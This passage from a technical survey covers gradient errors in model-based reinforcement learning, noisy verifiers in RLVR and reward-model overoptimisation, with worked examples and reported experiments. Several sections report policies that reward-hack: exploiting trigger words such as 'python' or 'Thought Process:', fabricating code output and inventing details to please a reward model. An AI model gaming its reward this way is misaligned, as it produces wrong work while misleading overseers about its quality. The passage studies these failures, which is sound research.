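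PAML's loss penalises the whole difference between the true gradient and the model's gradient, including both direction and length. If the true gradient is (3, 4), a model gradient of (6, 8) has an error of length 5, while (4, 3) has an error of length 1.4. The loss is therefore lower for (4, 3), although (6, 8) has exactly the right direction and needs only a smaller step size. GAMPS derives its weights from an upper bound on the length of the same difference, so its loss also penalises both kinds of error, though less directly. A loss based on 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients, would penalise only errors in direction.

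A small enough vector error still limits the angle between the model's gradient ĝ and the true gradient, as it did for the biased gradients of Ajalloeian and Stich. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a version of this limit in terms of the length of ĝ, which an engineer can measure. If the error is at most b and ĝ is longer than b, the sine of the angle is at most b/|ĝ|. If b is at least as large as |ĝ|, no direction is certain to improve the policy. Using the bound still requires a trustworthy value for b.

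Accurate predictions can guarantee a usable gradient direction, but the guarantee is not very useful. For a common family of random policies, Abachi and colleagues proved that the gradient error is at most proportional to the model's error in predicting the distribution of next states, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)². That factor is 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee requires an extremely accurate model.

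It also applies only to score-function gradients, which use the model to generate states but don't differentiate it. Backpropagation through the model does differentiate it, so small prediction errors can cause large gradient errors. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000a) to a prediction changes the prediction by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative with respect to a by up to 1.

*DRILL* (2026) applies the idea of training a model for its effect on the policy to models that predict images. It also introduces a test of whether the usual objective, reducing the error in the predicted pixels, improves the policy. The test measures the angle between the gradients of the pixel error and of the true return of a policy trained in the model, both with respect to the model's parameters. The score is 0 when reducing the pixel error also improves the policy, 1 when the two are unrelated and 2 when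 they conflict. The test estimates the effect on the return by making small changes in the simulator, so it works however the model is trained.

### Gradients through world models in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers now often backpropagate through learned models, which they call world models. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains humanoid robots by fitting a world model to windows of eight recorded steps and then differentiating the return through it. Several papers have measured how well such gradients agree with more accurate ones.

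*∇PO* (2026) and *∇Mimic* (2026), both on humanoid control, compared world-model gradients with exact gradients from a simulator. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) had no differentiable simulator, so it used a large learned model as its reference. Its method takes trajectories from the large model and derivatives from a small one, similar to the 2006 method. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) studied a method that chooses robot actions by following the gradient of predicted task progress, and compared that gradient with the effects of small changes to the executed actions.

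| World model | Reference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| *∇PO*, strong model | Exact simulator gradient | 0.94 |
| *∇PO*, weak model | Exact simulator gradient | below 0.5 |
| *∇Mimic*, weak model, early in training | Exact simulator gradient | 0.08 |
| *∇Mimic*, weak model, later | Exact simulator gradient | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| *Coupled Local and Global*, combined method | Gradient through the large model | 0.52 |
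| *Coupled Local and Global*, ordinary rollout | Gradient through the large model | 0.35 |
| *Progress Predicts Policy* | Measured effect of changing actions | 0.26 |

The figures of 0.52 and 0.35 are less informative than the others because the large model's own gradient may be wrong. The paper used the small model for its derivatives because this took much less time and memory. Differentiating the large model for a single state over 16 steps took 1.5 seconds and 45.6 GB of memory, while the combined method took 59 milliseconds and 3.6 GB.

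*Progress Predicts Policy* also provides direct evidence that prediction error and gradient error can be unrelated. It queried its model in two ways. The prediction error was 101 times that of assuming nothing changes in one case and 0.97 times in the other, yet the resulting gradients had almost the same cosine with the measured gradient, 0.26 and 0.27. Both values are low, but the average cosine was higher in states from successful attempts (0.38) than in states from failed ones (0.14).

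Training can succeed even when many individual gradients are badly wrong. With the weak model in *∇Mimic*, 13% to 30% of samples had a gradient opposed to the exact one. Two runs trained on these gradients scored 0.80 and 0.86 after three hours, compared with 0.91 for exact gradients under an earlier version of the training recipe.

Averaging is a likely reason that an inaccurate model can still give a usable direction. If 100 gradient samples share the same true direction and each has a cosine of 0.45 with it, their average has a cosine of 0.98, provided that their errors are independent. The cosine of a single sample can therefore make a world model look less useful for training than it is, although errors that the samples share do not average out.

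Dang and Edelkamp found that the length of a world model's gradient helps predict whether the gradient is reliable. Starting from 5,456 recorded states, they shifted the policy's actions slightly along the model's gradient for 64 steps and measured how much of the predicted gain appeared in the simulator.

| Length of the gradient | Share of the predicted gain that appeared |
|---|---|
| Below the median | 95% |
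| 3 to 10 times the median | 45% |
| 10 to 30 times the median | 7% |
| More than 30 times the median | none |

The long gradients failed for two reasons. For gradients between 3 and 10 times the median length, the model's predicted outcome for the shifted actions still matched its gradient, so the model was smooth but wrong about the simulator. Above 10 times the median, the model's predictions did not match its own gradient, so the derivative at a single point poorly predicted the effect of a change of any useful size, as in the sine example.

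A few very long gradients can dominate a batch, so limiting the length of each trajectory's gradient before averaging can improve the direction of the average. Clipping the batch gradient afterwards cannot do this because it changes only its length.

*IADD-TR* addresses the earlier problem of separating an action's effect from what would have happened anyway. Its model first predicts the immediate effect of the action and then how the environment evolves on its own. The agent takes no action in a tenth of its steps to make this separation possible.

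In a test on a simulated oscillator, increasing the share of zero actions from 0 to 40% raised the correlation between the learned and true immediate effects from 0.35 to 0.97. The error in predicting the next state hardly changed, so ordinary validation would not have shown the improvement. The result comes from a single training run.

The paper's cosine measurements on Hopper tested only its separate correction to the critic. The policies in that test came from ordinary training without the dynamics model, so the higher cosines do not show whether the model's two-stage design improves the gradient.

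When an accurate simulator is available, differentiating it avoids the problem. The software in *∇PO* computes exact gradients for one control step of 4,096 simulated humanoids in 1.78 milliseconds on a single graphics card, compared with 1.23 milliseconds for the simulation alone. Policies trained with these gradients learned faster per update than those trained on the strong world model. However, the gradients are exact only for the simulator, and a real robot may respond differently.

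## Random and systematic errors in a verifier

A verifier that scores each response 1 or 0 can err only by accepting a wrong response (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The effect on the gradient depends largely on whether these errors are random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if the probability also depends on something else, such as the format of the answer or a particular word in it.

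Suppose the verifier accepts any wrong response with probability a and rejects any correct one with probability b. If r is the true reward, wrong responses (r = 0) earn a on average and correct ones (r = 1) earn 1 − b, so the expected reward is

a + Y r, where Y = 1 − a − b.

Y is Youden's index, the true-positive rate 1 − b minus the false-positive rate a. The constant a works like a baseline. It drops out of the expected gradient because the average score is zero:

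E[ĝ] = a E[∇log π] + Y E[r ∇log π] = Y g.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, Y is 0.5. Correct responses earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference is half its true size. The expected gradient points in exactly the right direction but is half as long as it should be. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, Y is −0.1, so the expected gradient points in the opposite direction and is a tenth of its correct length.

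Random errors also add noise. In the earlier one-parameter case with a pass rate of 0.5, a perfect verifier gave a noise scale of zero, but one with random errors and Y = 0.5 gives about 3.

The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every prompt. If they vary, each prompt has its own factor Y, and unequal factors can change the direction of a batch's gradient, as with GRPO's division.

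### What GRPO's division does to the factor

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, which random errors change. If the pass rate is p, the verifier accepts a share μ = a + Yp of the responses. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the errors then multiply a prompt's GRPO gradient by

Y √(p(1 − p)) / √(μ(1 − μ)).

The table gives the weight on ∇p in large groups for a = 0.2 and b = 0.3.

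| Pass rate p | Weight, perfect verifier | Weight, noisy verifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 1.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 1.09 | 0.11 |

All the weights are positive, so each prompt's expected gradient keeps its direction. The noisy weights are much more equal than the clean ones. Since J weights every prompt equally, the expected batch gradient can be closer in direction to g with this noisy verifier than with a perfect one, though it is shorter and noisier. For Dr. GRPO, the ratio is 0.5 at every pass rate.

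### The share of wrong answers during training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed the effect of random errors through a whole training run. Take one prompt, let q = 1 − p be the share of wrong answers, and let one parameter control q. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by Y/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. The expected update to the parameter is q(1 − q) times this gap. A small change in the parameter changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, which brings in the same factor again. With a learning rate η,

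dq/dt = −η (Y/σ) q²(1 − q)².

Everything on the right except Y is positive, so the sign of Y determines the outcome. The share of wrong answers falls towards zero if Y is positive, stays the same on average if Y is zero, and rises towards one if Y is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive Y changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". They extend the result to prompts with many correct and wrong answers, still assuming that the errors depend only on correctness. There, the correct answer that is most common at the start gradually displaces the other correct ones.

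They estimate that training with Y = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps, but this is true only near a pass rate of one half, according to their own equation. The last column of the table above is also the ratio of learning speeds, so this verifier slows learning by a factor of about 8 at a pass rate of 0.01 and about 9 at 0.99.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and then flipped the result with the chosen probabilities. For each setting, they did five runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

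| Y | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Validation accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results change sign where the equation predicts. The runs stopped after two passes through the data with the noisy ones still behind, so they do not show that noisy runs eventually catch up. The collapse at Y = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer responses that exceeded the length limit. Those responses received a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered Y further.

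The two settings with Y = 0.3 differ in ways that Y does not capture. With only false negatives, every response the verifier accepts is correct, whereas with only false positives, about 17% of accepted responses are correct at the initial pass rate, so the gradient is noisier. GRPO's division also gives the false-negative setting a slightly larger weight, 0.75 rather than 0.60 at that pass rate in groups of 8. The theory predicts that the false-positive setting does better late in training, because the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only in proportion to 1/t with any. These runs ended far too early to reach that stage.

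### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. If a and b are known, an engineer can replace the verifier's reward with (reward − a)/Y, where Y = 1 − a − b, which equals the true reward on average. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, an accepted response gets 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. Correct responses then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

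El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this correction gives Dr. GRPO the right expected gradient. The correction has no effect on ordinary GRPO, whose normalisation cancels any such change of scale. For GRPO, they therefore also replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

Their experiments use the same pair of error rates for all prompts, so for Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies the reward gradient by 1/Y. The correction matters mainly because it restores the balance between the reward gradient and the KL penalty in their objective. Multiplying β by Y should restore the same balance.

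On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 65.9% accuracy when trained with random errors at a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. The correction raised this to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for training without errors. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% that model reached without errors. Removing the bias cannot explain a better result than training without errors, so chance or some other effect of the larger reward must have contributed.

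El Mansouri and colleagues also tested existing reward models, converting their scores to 1 or 0. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems, using deliberately damaged solutions as the wrong answers. The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points, with a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. On programming problems, the gain was at most 1.5 points.

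Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Correcting the rewards while keeping the same divisor should not change GRPO's advantages, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 with another.

### The same error rate in different arrangements

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both how often random errors occurred and how they occurred together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the fraction passed. The policy wrote 16 responses per problem, and the errors changed each time a problem came up again.

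| What each random decision flipped, with probability 10% | Best validation reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 |
| All results for all 16 responses | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all 16 responses | 0.893 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 |

All four noisy settings have the same expected reward, and therefore the same Y of 0.8, but they affect GRPO's advantages differently. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so the expected gradient is exactly 0.8 times the clean one for every prompt, ignoring clipping and a small penalty for responses without code.

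Flipping the verifier's verdict on one response at a time can give equally correct responses different advantages. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, every advantage should be zero, but wrongly rejecting one gives it an advantage of nearly −4. At a flip rate of 10%, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one such error. The resulting updates average out over many groups, but they add noise, which may explain the lower scores. Most of these settings had only two runs, so the exact score differences are uncertain.

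Plesner and colleagues tested more error rates with whole-group flips. Late in training, the average validation reward was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 at an error rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50%, where Y is zero, it fell to 0.355. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in reward at 20% extends to 2.9 percentage points, so these runs do not establish that errors at that rate are harmless.

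When a language model that predicted the results of the unit tests replaced the tests themselves, the errors were no longer random. The best true reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true reward fell. There was only one run with each judge, but this widening gap does not fit a gradient that points in the right direction and is only too small.

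### A wrong answer that the verifier always accepts

The scaling result fails if the verifier always makes the same mistake. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one particular wrong answer, and rejects everything else. Let the policy be a softmax with one parameter per answer, so that each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Let c be the share of correct answers, w the share of the accepted wrong answer, and n the share of rejected answers, treated as a single answer for simplicity.

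An answer's entry in the gradient is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the order correct, accepted wrong, rejected, the two gradients are

g = (c(1 − c), −cw, −cn) and ĝ = (cn, wn, −n(1 − n)).

The true objective J is c itself, so following ĝ changes c at the rate

g · ĝ = cn [n(2c + w) − w(w − c)].

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares c, w, n | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
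| True gradient g | (0.09, −0.02, −0.07) | (0.16, −0.12, −0.04) |
| Estimated gradient ĝ | (0.07, 0.14, −0.21) | (0.04, 0.12, −0.16) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Rate of change of c | +0.0182 | −0.0016 |
| Youden's index Y | 0.78 | 0.25 |

With Policy 1, training moves most of the probability it takes from rejected answers to the accepted wrong answer, but the correct answer still gains. With Policy 2, few rejected answers remain, and the accepted wrong answer takes some of its added probability from the correct one. The estimated gradient is 92 degrees from the true one, although Y is still 0.25. Random errors with the same Y would have raised c at a rate of 0.0104.

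Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), give the general condition for this reversal when training follows the exact gradient and the verifier never rejects correct answers. Correctness falls when the growing share of wrong answers among those accepted lowers it more than the rising acceptance rate raises it. For Policy 2, higher acceptance alone would add 0.0104 to the rate of change of c, but the shift towards the wrong answer subtracts 0.0120.

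They also derive the condition under which wrong answers take a growing share of the accepted ones. In this softmax example, it happens whenever w is larger than c. A run that starts from Policy 1 therefore looks successful at first. The correct share rises from 10% to about 17%, then falls back to 10% by the time the verifier accepts about 97% of responses. The correct share approaches zero if training continues long enough. Y remains positive throughout, so the rule for random errors would have predicted steady learning. If c had started out larger than w, the same verifier would have led to the correct answer.

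The starting policy matters this much because the verifier gives both answers the same reward, so the learned objective does not favour the correct one. If the verifier accepted the wrong answer only half the time, the correct answer would have a higher expected reward, and always giving it would maximise the learned objective.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of systematic verifier errors by training language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They built each error into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained the models for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

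| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
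| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both word triggers let the policy earn full reward for a wrong answer, but their effects differed greatly. The models earned the reward for "Certainly" by starting mostly correct reasoning with the word. For "python", they wrote code and then made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because the policy stopped producing them before it could exploit them.

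The initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. A verifier that accepted inaccurate answers only on one side of the correct value made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it ended with lower accuracy. An error did less harm when it occurred less consistently. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models no longer exploited the trigger, and training was almost as good as with no errors.

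Systematic rejections did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy still improved. The policy could not adapt in this way if a verifier rejected every correct answer in some subject.

### What real verifiers get wrong

Real verifiers make both random-looking and exploitable mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers. As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. Unit tests also err mostly by accepting wrong programs. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives Y = 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct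 answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives Y = 0.50.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms to measure how much the format of an answer matters. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on responses to the same prompt, so a group of 8 gives only as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent responses. Gupta and Joshi caution that differences in prompt difficulty could explain part of this correlation. If a checker rejects every correct response to a prompt for the same reason, GRPO gets no gradient from that prompt, which slows training but does not send it in the wrong direction.

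Language-model judges have weaknesses more like the "python" trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted it as an answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

Unit tests also have persistent errors, but these are not always easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared a small coding model trained on the original MBPP tests with one trained on a much larger set of tests. The original tests overstated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the model trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower than the other model, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

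About half of the programs that passed only the original tests were actually wrong, and their share did not grow during training. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of these errors were all different, so the policy probably had no common trick to learn. The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale.

Wrong answer keys do more harm than random flips because they can reward a mistake the model already tends to make. With a wrong key, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one, so Y is negative for that prompt. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as keys and found that accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct keys. Gupta and Joshi report that a correction based on error rates did not help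 with these keys, even when it used the true rates.

Random flips are therefore a reasonable substitute for errors that a policy cannot learn to trigger, but not for errors from exploitable judges or wrong answer keys. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Finding the errors during training

An engineer cannot tell from training data alone which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong. Neither a rising reward nor a more sophisticated monitor of the same record can show whether any are wrong, so the engineer also needs some independent judgments of correctness.

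Estimating a and b from the current policy's own responses shows whether Y is changing, but the example above shows that a positive Y is not enough. Labelling a sample of the accepted responses also shows whether a growing share of them are wrong. Moya and colleagues used such labels to adjust the training update, which reduced accepted errors and raised correctness in a language model whose accuracy had been falling.

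Occasionally using a trusted verifier can also help. In the arithmetic experiments, using one on every tenth step prevented most of the loss from triggers that caused a plateau. The "python" trigger still caused a collapse at that frequency, and preventing the collapse required using the trusted verifier on every second step.

Unit tests can be partly checked before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-positive reward each problem later produced.

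## Errors in a learned reward model

A reward model's mistakes depend on what a response contains. For example, it may overrate long answers, bulleted lists or confident details. Let e(y) be its error on response y, the learned reward minus the true one. The error in the expected gradient is then

ĝ − g = E[e(y) ∇log π(y)] = ∇E[e(y)].

The error in the policy gradient is itself a gradient, and it points towards the responses that the reward model overrates. It is zero when the reward model is off by a constant, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also treats as harmless. Random verifier errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so for any one prompt they only rescale the expected gradient. Errors that depend on other content in the response add another component to the gradient, which usually changes its direction.

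*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) trained two small policies, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, against two reward models from the same families. Both reward models ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The paper used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward. It then asked the policies factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, towns and companies.

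| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate, but their errors pushed training in different directions. The Qwen model scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented more specifics. The Llama model gave higher scores to responses that explained how to look up an answer, and policies trained on it largely stopped answering.

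The effect is different when a reward model fails to penalize a flaw in a response. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not a response repeated a user's wrong suggestion, although the true reward was much lower when it did. The true gradient would have made this behavior less likely, but the learned gradient had almost no component in that direction, and the behavior hardly changed.

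### Why the angle grows during training

The angle between ĝ and g can grow even if the reward model's errors stay the same. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The initial policy produces them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the reward model gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst and least likely. Suppose the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table uses the earlier formula for the final policy under a KL penalty of strength β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the initial policy.

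| Penalty β | Shares of the three responses | Average true quality | Angle between ĝ and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.743 | 9° |
| 0.2 | 68%, 28%, 5% | 0.794 | 24° |
| 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.818 | 62° |
| 0.05 | 75%, 2%, 23% | 0.780 | 166° |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.471 | 180° |

The angles are measured between the two reward gradients, without the penalty, for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. At first, both gradients mainly move probability from the second response to the first. Once the second response is rare, they mainly move probability between the first and the third, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

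A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the initial policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. The gradient can therefore stay biased even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy.

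Their remedy retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each pair the weight

π_now(y₁) π_now(y₂) / (π_initial(y₁) π_initial(y₂)).

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model without new labels by giving more weight to existing pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce. The weights add variance, and retraining after every update would take too much compute, so they retrained only at intervals. Their method outperformed standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks.

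### The measured rise and fall of true reward

In reward-model overoptimisation, the true reward first rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the full curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on those smaller models using PPO.

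Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold reward followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their peaks came later and were higher. With a = 1, for example, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10 to d = 20 and raises the gold reward there from 3.1 to 5.0.

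Gao and colleagues also explain why noise in the reward model is not enough to cause the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. When selection raises the learned reward by some amount, the true reward rises by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of that amount on average. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise acts like an error of magnitude. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

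A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any distance from the initial policy. It only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though this result may depend on the training settings. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should help more. If a and b stay constant, dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the final gold reward, so each round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains in experiments.

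Later work found similar curves with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used scores against written lists of criteria as the reward. On medical questions outside the training data, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%.

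The true reward sometimes falls without rising first, and sometimes levels off instead of falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run on legal questions in which accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty in their experiments, and the true reward levelled off. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in true reward.

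Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons M. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Letting K grow faster than log M therefore adds risk without raising this limit. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they generated up to 8,192 responses per prompt and varied how many of them it could choose from. The highest gold reward closely followed √log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, so extra comparisons soon bring small returns. These experiments selected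 from existing responses and did not train a policy.

### The angle between two reward functions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point η, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected reward is the inner product η · R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, the possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

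The angle between two reward functions is the angle between their vectors R, after removing any part that adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. It is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Unlike the angle between ĝ and g, it does not depend on the current policy. In the example with three responses, the rewards are 104 degrees apart but the gradients start only 9 degrees apart, because the angle between rewards gives the rare response as much weight as the common ones.

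If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, moving along the proxy reward from inside the polytope raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction can lower the true reward. For example, suppose the first of two coordinates cannot exceed 1. Let the proxy reward point along (0.8, 0.6) and the true reward along (0.96, −0.28), which is 53 degrees away. Inside the polytope, each unit moved along the proxy reward raises the true reward by 0.6. Once the first coordinate reaches 1, only the second can still grow, so each further unit raises the proxy reward by 0.6 but lowers the true reward by 0.28.

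This explanation leads to a rule for early stopping. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. In the example, sin 53° is 0.8 and the gain along the boundary is 0.6, so training stops at the boundary.

The rule can also stop training too soon. A true reward pointing along (0, 1) is also 53 degrees from the proxy, and it would have risen by one unit for each unit moved along the boundary. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

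An engineer also needs a trustworthy value for θ. A reader of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment that no such value exists in the usual real-world cases. For example, a bounty on dead snakes, meant to reduce the snake population, led people to farm snakes. Once snake farms existed, the number of dead snakes was not even a rough measure of success.

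### When an error helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in the reward speed up training on the true reward. All the accounts so far treat such errors as harmful or at best harmless. This result is the strongest challenge to the claim that an error in the gradient's direction is worse than one in its magnitude, because the errors that help can greatly change the direction.

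They divide errors by their effect on training:

- Harmful errors include giving a bad response the highest reward, which can make it the policy's final choice. Giving a common bad response a middling reward can also do harm, because the policy may linger on it before finding something better.
- Benign errors have little effect. If a response's learned reward is below the policy's initial average, the response generally loses probability, and its exact score matters little. Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first.
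- Beneficial errors give a low reward to a response that is mediocre but common, which stops the policy from settling on it.

The guarantee for rare responses weakens quickly during training. In the simplest setting, the largest share it covers shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of training time. The earlier example, in which a bad response started at 2%, shows what can happen later in training.

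An error in the reward model can be beneficial. Suppose a softmax policy has a separate parameter for each of three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and whose initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. Each entry of the gradient is then the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly gives the second response a reward of 0.

| | Rewards 1, 0.5, 0 | Rewards 1, 0, 0 |
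|---|---|---|
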